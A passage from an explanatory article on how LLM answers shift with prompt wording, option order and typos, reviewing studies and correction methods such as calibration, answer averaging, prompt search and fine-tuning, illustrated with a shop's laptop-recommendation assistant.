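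Performance fell by 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, and by 8% for GPT-4. The 8% figure probably understates GPT-4's worst case, because the researchers tested it on prompts they had optimised against ChatGPT. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about a third to about a fifth, which fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning.

PromptRobust's figures show how badly a model can do when someone searches for wording that makes it fail. Ordinary users don't choose their words that way, so the figures are little help in estimating how often ordinary rewording causes errors.

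### When the grader causes the difference

Many studies of this kind grade answers with simple programs, which can count a change in the model's phrasing as a change in its answer. In FormatSpread's main results, for instance, an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than the others. But if the template asks for a reply such as "I have chosen option B", the model's next token will probably be "I", and the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point may be weak evidence of its choice.

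In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They graded the answers both with conventional programs and with an LLM judge, a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched that answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when graded by the conventional program. The standard deviation was 0.28, and it fell to 0.005, or half a percentage point, with the LLM judge. (The paper gives the remaining range as 0.17, which is impossible for 12 values with that standard deviation and is probably a typo for 0.017.) For an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018, which suggests that conventional grading had also exaggerated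 the sensitivity of models from FormatSpread's time. Hua and colleagues did not regrade FormatSpread's own tasks, so their results don't show how much of the 76-point gap was real.

They also asked three people to grade a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, with one model's answers under all 12 templates. The people agreed closely with the LLM judge. Their grades also show how often a question's result stayed the same:

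| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional grading | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The MATH row supports Hua and colleagues' main argument. The conventional grader for MATH can recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and it produced rankings as stable as the LLM judge's. So a conventional grader can work well if it accepts the different forms a correct answer may take.

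The results in the other rows are less reassuring. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking of the four open models still changed considerably between templates. Hua and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes three stronger commercial models, and a ranking is less likely to change when some models are far ahead of the others.

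Across all six benchmarks, the result stayed the same under every template for 73% of the questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But for the rest, about 80 of the 300 questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Averages can hide these changes because flips in opposite directions cancel out, as in the laptop table.

The MATH templates differed in their worked examples as well as their wording, so wording alone may not account for the full 73%. But a model that replaces one wrong answer with another counts as unchanged, so the answers may have changed more often than their correctness did.

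GPQA was probably the least stable because its questions are hard. When a model has less evidence for any one option, its top options are more often nearly tied, and a slight change of wording can change which one it picks.

### Separating wording from chance

Some answers would have changed even if the researchers had sent the same template 12 times. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, even when the software always chose the most probable token.

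The same study then gave models five attempts at each question, either with one wording or with five equivalent ones. Using five wordings raised the share of questions a model got right at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, and lowered the share it got right every time by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both effects were statistically significant in 11 of 12 settings. Wording therefore affects answers beyond chance variation, and repeating a single prompt overstates how reliable a model is for users who phrase things differently.

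LLM judges need the same check, since their instructions are prompts too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items to assess. Each item came with two versions of the instruction, one asking, say, whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The researchers sent each version twice and subtracted one agreement rate from the other:

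$$\Delta=\text{agreement between wordings}-\text{agreement between repeats}$$

A judge that agreed with itself on 97% of repeats but only 92% of rewordings would score −5 points. This score can mislead when a judge is very erratic, because its agreement is already low and can't fall much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore did not interpret results from judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time.

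Rewording reduced agreement on all four of the benchmark's tasks, and on two of them the effect exceeded the study's threshold for a meaningful difference. Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was the least stable task, with an effect about three times as large as the next. An earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn partly because one of its templates reversed the meaning of yes and no, which would have made a perfectly consistent judge look inconsistent on those questions.

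Smaller studies also found that judges depend on their instructions:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent prompts led GPT-4o mini to the same majority verdict on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 7 of 10.
- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which concerns judges of how models use tools, found that minor changes of wording could shift a judge's agreement score by 1 to 5 points. Changing the temperature shifted it by 0.6 points at most.
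- *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked for a remedy in 50 judging prompts. None of six features, such as telling the judge that it is an expert, consistently made different models agree more.

These results do not overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues, because their judge only had to compare each response with a known correct answer, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge barely changed the scores. The results matter more for a shop that asks a model to rate the helpfulness of its assistant's recommendations, since there is no correct answer to compare them with.

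### Facts and opinions

Questions about opinions have no correct answer to hold a model in place. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared them with factual questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0. The factual questions came from three multiple-choice benchmarks, and the opinion questions from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and a set of questions about values. The table gives the average consistency for each type of change:

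| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

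Kamal and colleagues conclude that the order of the options causes by far the most instability. That conclusion depends on whether they compared the letters the models chose or the options those letters stood for. When they replaced the labels, they translated the answers back, so "1" and "A" counted as the same answer if they referred to the same option. For shuffled options, they describe tracking the correct answer but do not mention translating the models' letters back before computing consistency.

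Without that step, the consistency score would be badly misleading. Suppose the correct option appears once in each of four positions. A model that always picks it would answer A, B, C and D and score 0.25, while a model that ignored the question and always answered A would score 1.

The scores suggest that this happened. If consistency is based on content, a question's score can't be lower than the share of prompts that the model answers correctly. An average of 0.485 would therefore mean an accuracy below 49% on the shuffled factual questions. Hua and colleagues tested small models from the same four families on ARC-Challenge, one of the same benchmarks, and found accuracies of 83% to 90%. This is not proof, because Kamal and colleagues do not give their models' versions and their other two benchmarks may be harder. But the very low scores are probably due, at least in part, to shuffling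 having changed the letter of the correct answer.

The comparison between facts and opinions is safer. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions, so opinions are still less stable. The gap is largest for layout and almost disappears for synonyms. A model's answer to one version of a political survey is therefore weak evidence of a settled opinion, particularly if nobody has tried another layout.

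Individual cases can be much more extreme. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested whether models adopt a target answer that the prompt asserts. In a small test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, Qwen3-8B chose the target answer in 70.8% of 48 cases with the original wording and in 4.2% with a paraphrase. Every answer was readable, so extraction failures don't explain the drop. However, the study notes that the paraphrase may have changed what the test measured.

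By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found, in a check of 262 questions, that its results held after a model paraphrased them. The paper's questions ask, for example, whether to attend first to a watercolour or to a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. The paper does not claim that every rewording would leave the results unchanged.

### Word choice and health advice

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind the 2021 theory of in-context learning) had Gemini write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Another model answered all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores varied less across their different wordings. A straight line relating average score to standard deviation accounted for 70% of the variation, and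 the researchers call this relationship a scaling law.

Much of that relationship could be arithmetic, because one low score among high ones lowers the average and increases the variation, whatever caused it. Eleven answers that all score 90 have an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 0. If one of them drops to 20, the average falls to 84 and the standard deviation rises to 20.

The variants also changed more than the wording. Some added several sentences of irrelevant background, and others made the request vaguer. The researchers told the judge to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences, which would make the scores differ even between equally good answers.

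In a more useful, practical test, they had a program rewrite prompts with technical terms and explicit instructions, such as asking for a step-by-step derivation, and tested 2,000 samples for each type of task. For code, the standard deviation fell by 40.7% on a measure of word overlap and by 40.4% on the judge's scores, while the judge's average score rose from 77 to 83. Creative writing also became more uniform, but its average score fell from 79 to 73, and medical answers became slightly worse.

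Part of the added stability came from asking for something narrower. A request to sort a list lets the model choose the algorithm, and naming one removes that choice. The same should hold for the shop. If the prompt says only "Recommend a laptop", the criteria the model uses depend on its priors. "Recommend the laptop with the longest battery life under the customer's budget" would probably give steadier answers, but worse ones for customers who care more about weight.

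Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, replaced medical terms with synonyms and rearranged sentences in 100 exam questions, then tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. In one example, rearranging the prompt changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs.

Alkaeed reports that overall accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%, but those numbers match the paper's figures for valid responses, and a response can be valid while giving the wrong diagnosis. The study is therefore evidence that rewording made the models slightly worse at producing usable answers, but it doesn't show how often rewording changed the diagnosis.

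### Tests on frontier models

More capable models still make mistakes when the wording changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 alongside open models. For each type of change, the table gives the accuracy lost to the most harmful version, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks:

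| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other word-level noise | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The commercial models were much less sensitive to padding than the small Llama model, but GPT-5 lost about as much accuracy to word-level noise as the Llama model did. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not hold for its usual settings. When Claude wrote out its reasoning first, its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

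Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in whether the commercial models' answers were correct. They ran each test once, so that share includes random variation between runs. A single type of change also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, had similar trouble with typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words to a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning turned off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with high reasoning effort. Each average covers only 400 questions, so the larger drop with reasoning may be partly chance, but reasoning clearly did not solve the problem.

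Some of these wrong answers were unavoidable because the typos also affected numbers. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that solves the altered problem correctly will still be marked wrong. In a separate analysis of four open models on maths problems, swapped characters turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Adding filler words such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models.

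### How much of the sensitivity is real

For clearly worded questions with known answers, most of the very large swings in average accuracy appear to be measurement error. When an LLM judge graded the answers, the seven models that Hua and colleagues tested on ARC-Challenge had standard deviations in accuracy of 0.5 to 2 percentage points across prompt templates. A study that reports swings of tens of points should therefore show that its grader recognises every form of a correct answer and that altering the prompts did not change the correct answer.

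The changes in individual answers are mostly real. They appeared when people graded the responses by hand, and they occur more often between different wordings than between repeats of the same wording. In the hand-graded sample, at least one of 12 templates changed the result for 12% to 48% of questions, depending on the benchmark. An unknown part of this comes from chance and, for MATH, from differences in the worked examples. Typing errors affect average accuracy more than wording does, even in recent models, though some typing errors destroy information that no model could recover.

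So two templates with the same average score may still lead to different laptop recommendations for many of the shop's customers. To find out, the developer would need to run both templates on the same requests and compare the recommendations for each customer. The developer would also need to run each template more than once to see how many recommendations change by chance.

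## Correcting known tendencies without retraining the model

A shop that builds on another company's model usually can't change its weights. It can still change the prompt, ask the same question several times, or adjust the probabilities that come back. These are the main methods:

| Method | What it targets | Access it needs | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Answer words that the prompt favours | Token probabilities | One per question, plus about three per prompt |
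| Batch calibration | Answer words that the prompt favours | Token probabilities for a batch of real questions | One per question |
| PriDe | Option letters and positions | Token probabilities, or many sampled answers | Slightly more than one per question |
| Averaging over orders | Option letters and positions | Answers only | One per order |
| Combining phrasings | Wording | Answers only | One per phrasing |
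| Examples and constraints | Any lean that the prompt can outweigh | Control of the prompt | One per question, with a longer prompt |
| Automatic prompt search | Wording | Answers, and usually questions with known answers | Many during the search, then one per question |

### Measuring the lean with an empty question

Suppose the shop also uses a model to sort reviews into positive and negative, with a few sorted reviews in the prompt as examples. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often among the examples or near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. When a prompt gave three positive reviews and then a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

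Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the combined effect of these leans and removes it:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the review with something empty, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability $c_i$ that the model gives to each answer.
3. For every real review, divide the probability $p_i$ of each answer by $c_i$, and choose the answer with the largest result.

Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives

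$$q_i=\frac{p_i/c_i}{\sum_j p_j/c_j}$$

Suppose the model gives the empty review probabilities of 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the real review's probabilities by the empty review's gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. In log-odds, the real review scored 0.41 in favour of positive and the empty one scored 0.85, so the real review's text shifted the score by 0.44 towards negative.

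Zhao and colleagues averaged three empty inputs, which adds three calls for each prompt however many reviews the shop has. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. (The paper's summary gives these 30 points as the maximum gain, but its table includes a larger one, from 22.0% to 59.7% on encyclopedia topics.)

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 had no instruction tuning at the time. Even then, the method added little to a prompt that already worked. With eight examples, the largest model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The gain also depended on the choice of empty input. In one test on film reviews, "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, and "the man" raised it to 79.4%.

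### When the correction makes answers worse

An empty input may not be neutral. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested contextual calibration on a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match, which biases the model towards classifying them as belonging together. Dividing the model's answer probabilities by those it gave for "N/A" reduced the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%, not far above guessing. Using random words from the same subject area instead of "N/A" gave 65.6%, still well below the uncalibrated accuracy. Over 13 tasks, contextual calibration lowered this model's average accuracy from 66.2% to 62.4%, but raised that of the larger PaLM 2-L from 75.2% to 77.8%.

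Zhou and colleagues proposed measuring the model's bias toward certain answers on real inputs instead. Batch calibration averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of inputs, then subtracts that average from the answer's score on each input. It requires no extra model calls or knowledge of the correct answers, and about ten inputs were enough for most of the benefit. The average accuracies rose to 74.4% and 81.1%.

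Both methods assume that the model's lean is an error, but it may reflect how common the answers really are. In the worked example, suppose that 60% of the reviews that the model scores at 0.6 really are positive. The correction then lowers accuracy on those reviews from 60% to 40%.

Batch calibration can even bias the predictions of an unbiased model. Suppose such a model scores eight positive reviews at +2 in log-odds and two negative ones at −2. The average is 1.2 because most of the reviews are positive, but the method treats it as model bias and subtracts it from every score. A mildly positive review at +0.5 then drops to −0.7 and is classified as negative.

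Batch calibration reduced PaLM 2-L's accuracy on two tests of whether sentences mean the same thing, from 73.2% to 70.4% on one and from 82.6% to 79.6% on the other. In both datasets one answer is more common than the other, which may partly explain the drop, though the smaller model's accuracy improved on both.

A developer who has some labelled examples can reduce this risk. Zhou and colleagues used 128 per class to choose how much of the measured lean to subtract, which raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy by one more point. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) computed the averages on a set with equal numbers of each correct answer, so any remaining difference had to come from the model, and they found that about 100 questions were enough.

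### Calibration on newer models

Bhatt and Ivanova compared their method with the two older ones on Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction tuning. Averaging their results by the number of answer options gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Correction | Base model, 2–3 options | Base model, 4 options | Instruction-tuned, 2–3 options | Instruction-tuned, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
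| Contextual calibration | +9.6 | −11.0 | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Batch calibration | +11.0 | −0.2 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| RBCorr | +11.9 | −0.3 | +2.8 | −0.1 |

The instruction-tuned model had less to gain from correction, mostly because it was less biased to begin with. On four-option questions, contextual calibration created a bias toward some answer letters, the problem it was meant to fix. Before calibration, about 4% of the base model's answers to social science questions would have had to change for it to use all four letters equally. After calibration, 39% would have had to change.

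Calibration also needs a short, fixed list of possible answers. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that contextual calibration considers only the first token of an answer, such as "Ab" for "Abbreviation", and that this kind of correction can't be applied to free text. When a shop assistant writes two sentences about a laptop, for example, there is no fixed set of answer probabilities for the method to divide.

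This correction is also less effective for models that reason before they answer. By the time such a model writes its answer, its reasoning has usually determined what the answer will be, and the chosen token may have a probability of 99%. Dividing out a 70% lean towards that answer lowers the probability only to 98%. The correction doesn't undo any effect the lean had on the reasoning.

Applying a correction at every step of text generation may not work either. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. The correction worked in only 4 of 96 test conditions.

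### Removing a preference for option letters

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested models on a multiple-choice exam with all the correct answers moved to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 60.9% (D) to 74.2% (C).

Each answer letter normally appears in the same position, so the researchers separated the two to find which one affected accuracy more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied depending on which letter was correct, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. This fell to 1.0 when the researchers removed the letters and had the model write out its choice, but only to 5.1 when they kept the letters and shuffled them among the positions. The letters were therefore the main cause of the variation for this model. Other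 models also favoured certain positions, with no regular pattern.

Their correction, PriDe, removes both leans together:

1. Take a small sample of questions and ask each one in several rotated orders, so that every option appears once under every letter.
2. For each letter, average the log-probabilities over the orders. Each letter has now stood for every option once, so the options' merits cancel out and the lean towards the letter remains.
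3. Average these leans over the sample, and divide them out of the answers to all other questions.

For $n$ options in $n$ rotated orders, the lean towards letter $d$ is

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\log P(d\mid \text{order } r)\right)$$

In the earlier test of the shop's assistant, the first-listed laptop got 80% in one order and 40% in the other. If the first-listed laptop is always labelled A, averaging the log-odds gives the same 0.49 as before, which corresponds to a 62% probability for A. If option A gets 55% for a later customer, subtracting 0.49 from its log-odds lowers it to 43%, and the assistant recommends B.

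With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe needs an average of 1.15 calls per question, compared with 4 for rotating the options in every question and 24 for trying every order. The saving depends on having access to the model's answer probabilities and on its bias toward particular option letters being similar across questions. The probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the researchers estimated them from 100 sampled answers, which makes the method expensive for a live application.

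Recent results are mixed. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, asked each question in all 24 orders. The table gives accuracy and per-question consistency across those orders:

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy with PriDe | Consistency before | Consistency with PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 73.0% | 79.1% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
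| Llama 3.1 8B, TinyMMLU | 54.2% | 59.7% | 68.9% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 27.3% | 31.0% | 40.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 94.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, TinyMMLU | 76.5% | 79.9% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 40.4% | 49.7% | 59.9% | 73.1% |

PriDe raised consistency most on GPQA, the hardest of the three tests. But it made Llama much less consistent on JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges. The share of answer pairs that got the same verdict in both orders fell from 34.8% to 16.2%.

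These corrections can also fail on rating scales. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models rate texts on a numbered scale and then reversed the numbers, so that 5 meant "very negative" instead of "very positive". On Qwen3-8B, both corrections increased the share of ratings that changed, PriDe by 0.7 percentage points and contextual calibration by 3.3.

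This is probably because the number the model leans towards depends on the review. A model that associates 5 with praise will lean towards 5 for a good review and towards 1 for a bad one. These leans largely cancel when averaged over many reviews, so a single correction per number can't remove them.

### Asking several times and combining the answers

An application can ask the question in several orders and average the results instead of estimating a lean. The Alder gets 80% when listed first and 60% when listed second, which averages to 70% whichever laptop the shop lists first. If the application can't see the probabilities, it can count which laptop the model names most often.

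If the average includes every possible order, the list's original order can't affect the result, apart from chance. But this takes 6 calls for three laptops and 120 for five. Rotating the list takes only 3 or 5 calls and puts each laptop in each position once, but it keeps most neighbours together, so a different starting list can still give a different result. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed to run every order by processing the shared question text once and reusing the stored result.

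Shuffling the list once for each customer requires no extra model calls. It doesn't make any single recommendation more reliable, but it stops the same laptop from getting the best position every time. Neither method removes a preference for the Alder's name, because the name stays the same in every order.

The same idea works for wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a method called Ask Me Anything, which turns each input into several differently phrased questions and combines the answers. A related method, self-consistency, samples several lines of reasoning from one prompt and takes the most common answer. This reduces chance variation but can't remove the effect of wording, because the wording never changes.

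Voting across phrasings helps if different phrasings cause different mistakes. If a model answers each phrasing correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if it answers each correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. A strong prior tends to cause the same mistake in every phrasing. On the 100-metre car wash question, a vote across phrasings would have been unanimous and wrong for six of the seven models.

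Reasoning models may gain little from these corrections on questions they already answer well. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Changing the prompt, shuffling the options and taking a majority of five answers had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored 97% to 99% throughout, which left almost no errors to correct. A model that scores 98% with each of two prompts can be right with one and wrong with the other on at most 4% of the questions.

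Harder questions leave more room for the order of the options to affect a model's answers. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that reordering the options or moving the correct one usually changed scores on GPQA Diamond by more than 5 points.

Reasoning before judging can make a model less sensitive to the order of the answers it compares. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before comparing answers from the benchmark MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 25.2% to 68.2%. On GPQA, however, reasoning raised consistency from 40.0% to 53.9% but lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 24.5%.

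Frontier models' answers still depend on order when the models don't use extended reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked ten of these models to rate film reviews from 1 to 5. Reversing the scale changed 8.5% to 19.5% of each model's ratings, with GPT-5.4 the lowest and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick tied for the highest. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5.4 changed 10% of its ratings when the scale was reversed and 5% when the researchers repeated the prompt unchanged, so about half of the changes could have been due to chance.

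### Outweighing a prior with examples or constraints

Calibration changes the output after the model has processed the prompt. A developer can also add evidence to the prompt itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with pictures in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They showed models edited images, such as a peacock with three legs, and asked how many legs were visible. A model answered two, either because it couldn't count the legs or because its learned association between birds and two legs had overridden what was in the picture.

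To find out whether the model couldn't read the edited images or was relying on its prior, the researchers added solved examples with other animals and objects. They balanced the answers so the model couldn't improve by copying the most common one. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 percentage points on the edited images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, it should have gained about equally on both. The model could evidently read the edited images but had been relying on its prior.

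Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters gained less from the examples, and their results barely changed when the examples had the wrong answers, which suggests that they hardly used them. Examples also couldn't give a model a visual skill it lacked. On the counting task, the largest model gained 29.4 points on edited images but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones.

That loss may be partly due to overcorrection. Where possible, half of the examples were edited images, so the prompt also made strange animals seem common. Likewise, a shop that filled its prompt with examples of customers the Alder didn't suit could put off customers who would be happy with it.

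In the text experiment with a reversed rating scale, the standard prompt for Qwen3-8B defined each number and gave five examples per rating. When Wang and Zhou's team removed the definitions but kept the examples, the share of judgments that changed when the scale was reversed rose by 48.8 points. It rose by only 6.9 points when they removed the examples but kept the definitions, and accuracy improved by 7.1 points. A one-line definition therefore did far more than 10 to 25 examples to override the usual meaning of the numbers. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a larger one might learn more from examples.

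Instructions seem to work best when they give the model specific information. In the original PriDe tests, the researchers told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options had been shuffled and to consider them without bias. The standard deviation across letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Unlike an instruction such as "5 means very negative," an appeal to be fair contains no information about which answer is right, and the model may not be able to detect its own bias.

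For the laptop assistant, a useful constraint might be "Recommend only laptops with at least 10 hours of battery life". To reduce the Alder's chance from 95% to 5%, the constraint must count as 361-to-1 evidence against it. If the requirement is absolute, it is safer for the shop's software to remove unsuitable laptops before the list reaches the model.

### Searching for a better prompt automatically

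Developers often improve prompts by trial and error, but a program can do this faster by generating candidate wordings, testing them on sample questions, and repeatedly varying the best ones. Sadrieh describes several versions of this method. COPLE replaces words one at a time, starting with those that affect the results most. ZOPO uses a statistical model to guess which wordings are worth testing, so it needs fewer queries. BATprompt is designed specifically for robustness and needs no access to the model's weights. It damages the input text with errors such as typos, then has a language model revise the prompt until it works better on the damaged text.

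The wording that wins such a search usually scores higher than its true accuracy. Suppose 50 wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the program tests each one on its own set of 100 questions. The best of them will score about 89% by luck alone. Developers therefore need to test the winner again on questions that the search didn't use.

There may also be no single best wording. Sadrieh tested four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variation in results for individual questions came from the interaction between template and question. A template that helped with one question often hurt performance on another. This favours combining several phrasings over searching for one, although combining them multiplies the computation needed for every answer, while a search is mostly done once.

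A prompt chosen for one model may be a poor choice for another. Wang and Zhou's team selected prompt settings that worked well on Qwen3-8B, such as the type of label and the number of examples, and tried them on three other models. With the settings chosen for accuracy, the gain over the standard prompt was 8.0 points smaller on Ministral-3-8B than on Qwen3-8B, 13.7 points smaller on Gemma3-12B and 18.7 points smaller on Granite-4-8B. Gemma and Granite started 9 to 11 points ahead of Qwen, so they had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the result for Ministral. Settings chosen to keep ratings stable when the scale was reversed also worked less well on all three models, by 0.5 to 5.8 points.

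Moving to a new task causes similar trouble. Sadrieh notes that developers have to run the search again whenever the task changes.

### Which corrections carry over

Bhatt and Ivanova measured corrections in one setting and applied them in another, changing only the dataset, the model or the prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in lean and the gain in accuracy:

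| What changed | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 22% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 10% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 10% | 0.0 points |

The success rates understate how well the corrections transfer, because many of the original corrections improved accuracy by less than a point, and chance can easily erase a fifth of such a small gain. But the average changes also show that a correction helps somewhat on a new dataset and hardly at all with a new model or prompt format.

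PriDe's original tests were more encouraging. A model's preference for certain answer letters, measured in one subject area, could still be used to correct its answers in others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. These tests kept the same model and the same four-option format, and transfer is most likely under those conditions.

Adding examples to the prompt can reverse a model's bias. Llama-30B avoided the letter C with no examples and favoured it with five. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem for applications that choose new examples for every question. They would have to measure the bias each time, which takes a lot of computation, or use a correction that may no longer fit.

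Averaging over orders doesn't have this problem, because it stores no measurement that could go out of date. It also suits the laptop assistant, which writes free text and may run on a model with hidden probabilities. Rotating three laptops takes three calls per customer instead of one. If the three calls produce three different recommendations, there is no clear favourite, and the assistant would do better to ask the customer what else they need from a laptop.

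## Training models to treat reworded prompts alike

Training can reduce a model's sensitivity to wording. Asking the model several times and combining the answers leaves that sensitivity unchanged and adds to the cost of every request. The model's provider can do the training, and so can a shop that runs an open model, by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on examples of the shop's own task).

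Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For a prompt $x$ with correct answer $y$, the loss is usually $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, which shrinks as the model gives $y$ more probability. If every training example uses the same template, the model may learn to do the task well only with that template.

### Training on many phrasings

The simplest remedy leaves the loss alone and varies the template. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, had ten language models write 400 training prompts for each task. Their program picks one at random, trains with it for a few steps, then picks another. They tested Llama 3 8B on 50 prompts that it had not seen in training, and averaged the results over five tests of reading and common sense:

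| Fine-tuning | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 8.4 points |
| One prompt written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 points |
| One prompt found by automatic search (ZOPO) | 83.3% | 3.6 points |
| Many prompts (PAFT, default settings) | 87.5% | 1.3 points |

About ten training prompts were usually enough for most of the benefit.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected form. On one test with two options per question, the model without fine-tuning scored 45%, worse than guessing, so the grading software probably couldn't read some of its answers. The PAFT model also finished the tests in about a quarter of the time the other fine-tuned models took, which Wei and colleagues attribute to shorter answers.

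### Penalising different answers

A model can also learn from a direct penalty for answering two wordings differently. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, applied this method, PPCL, to commands for a voice assistant, such as "wake me up at five am this week". The model has to identify the intent (setting an alarm) and the details (the time and date). Training pairs each command with a reworded version and minimises

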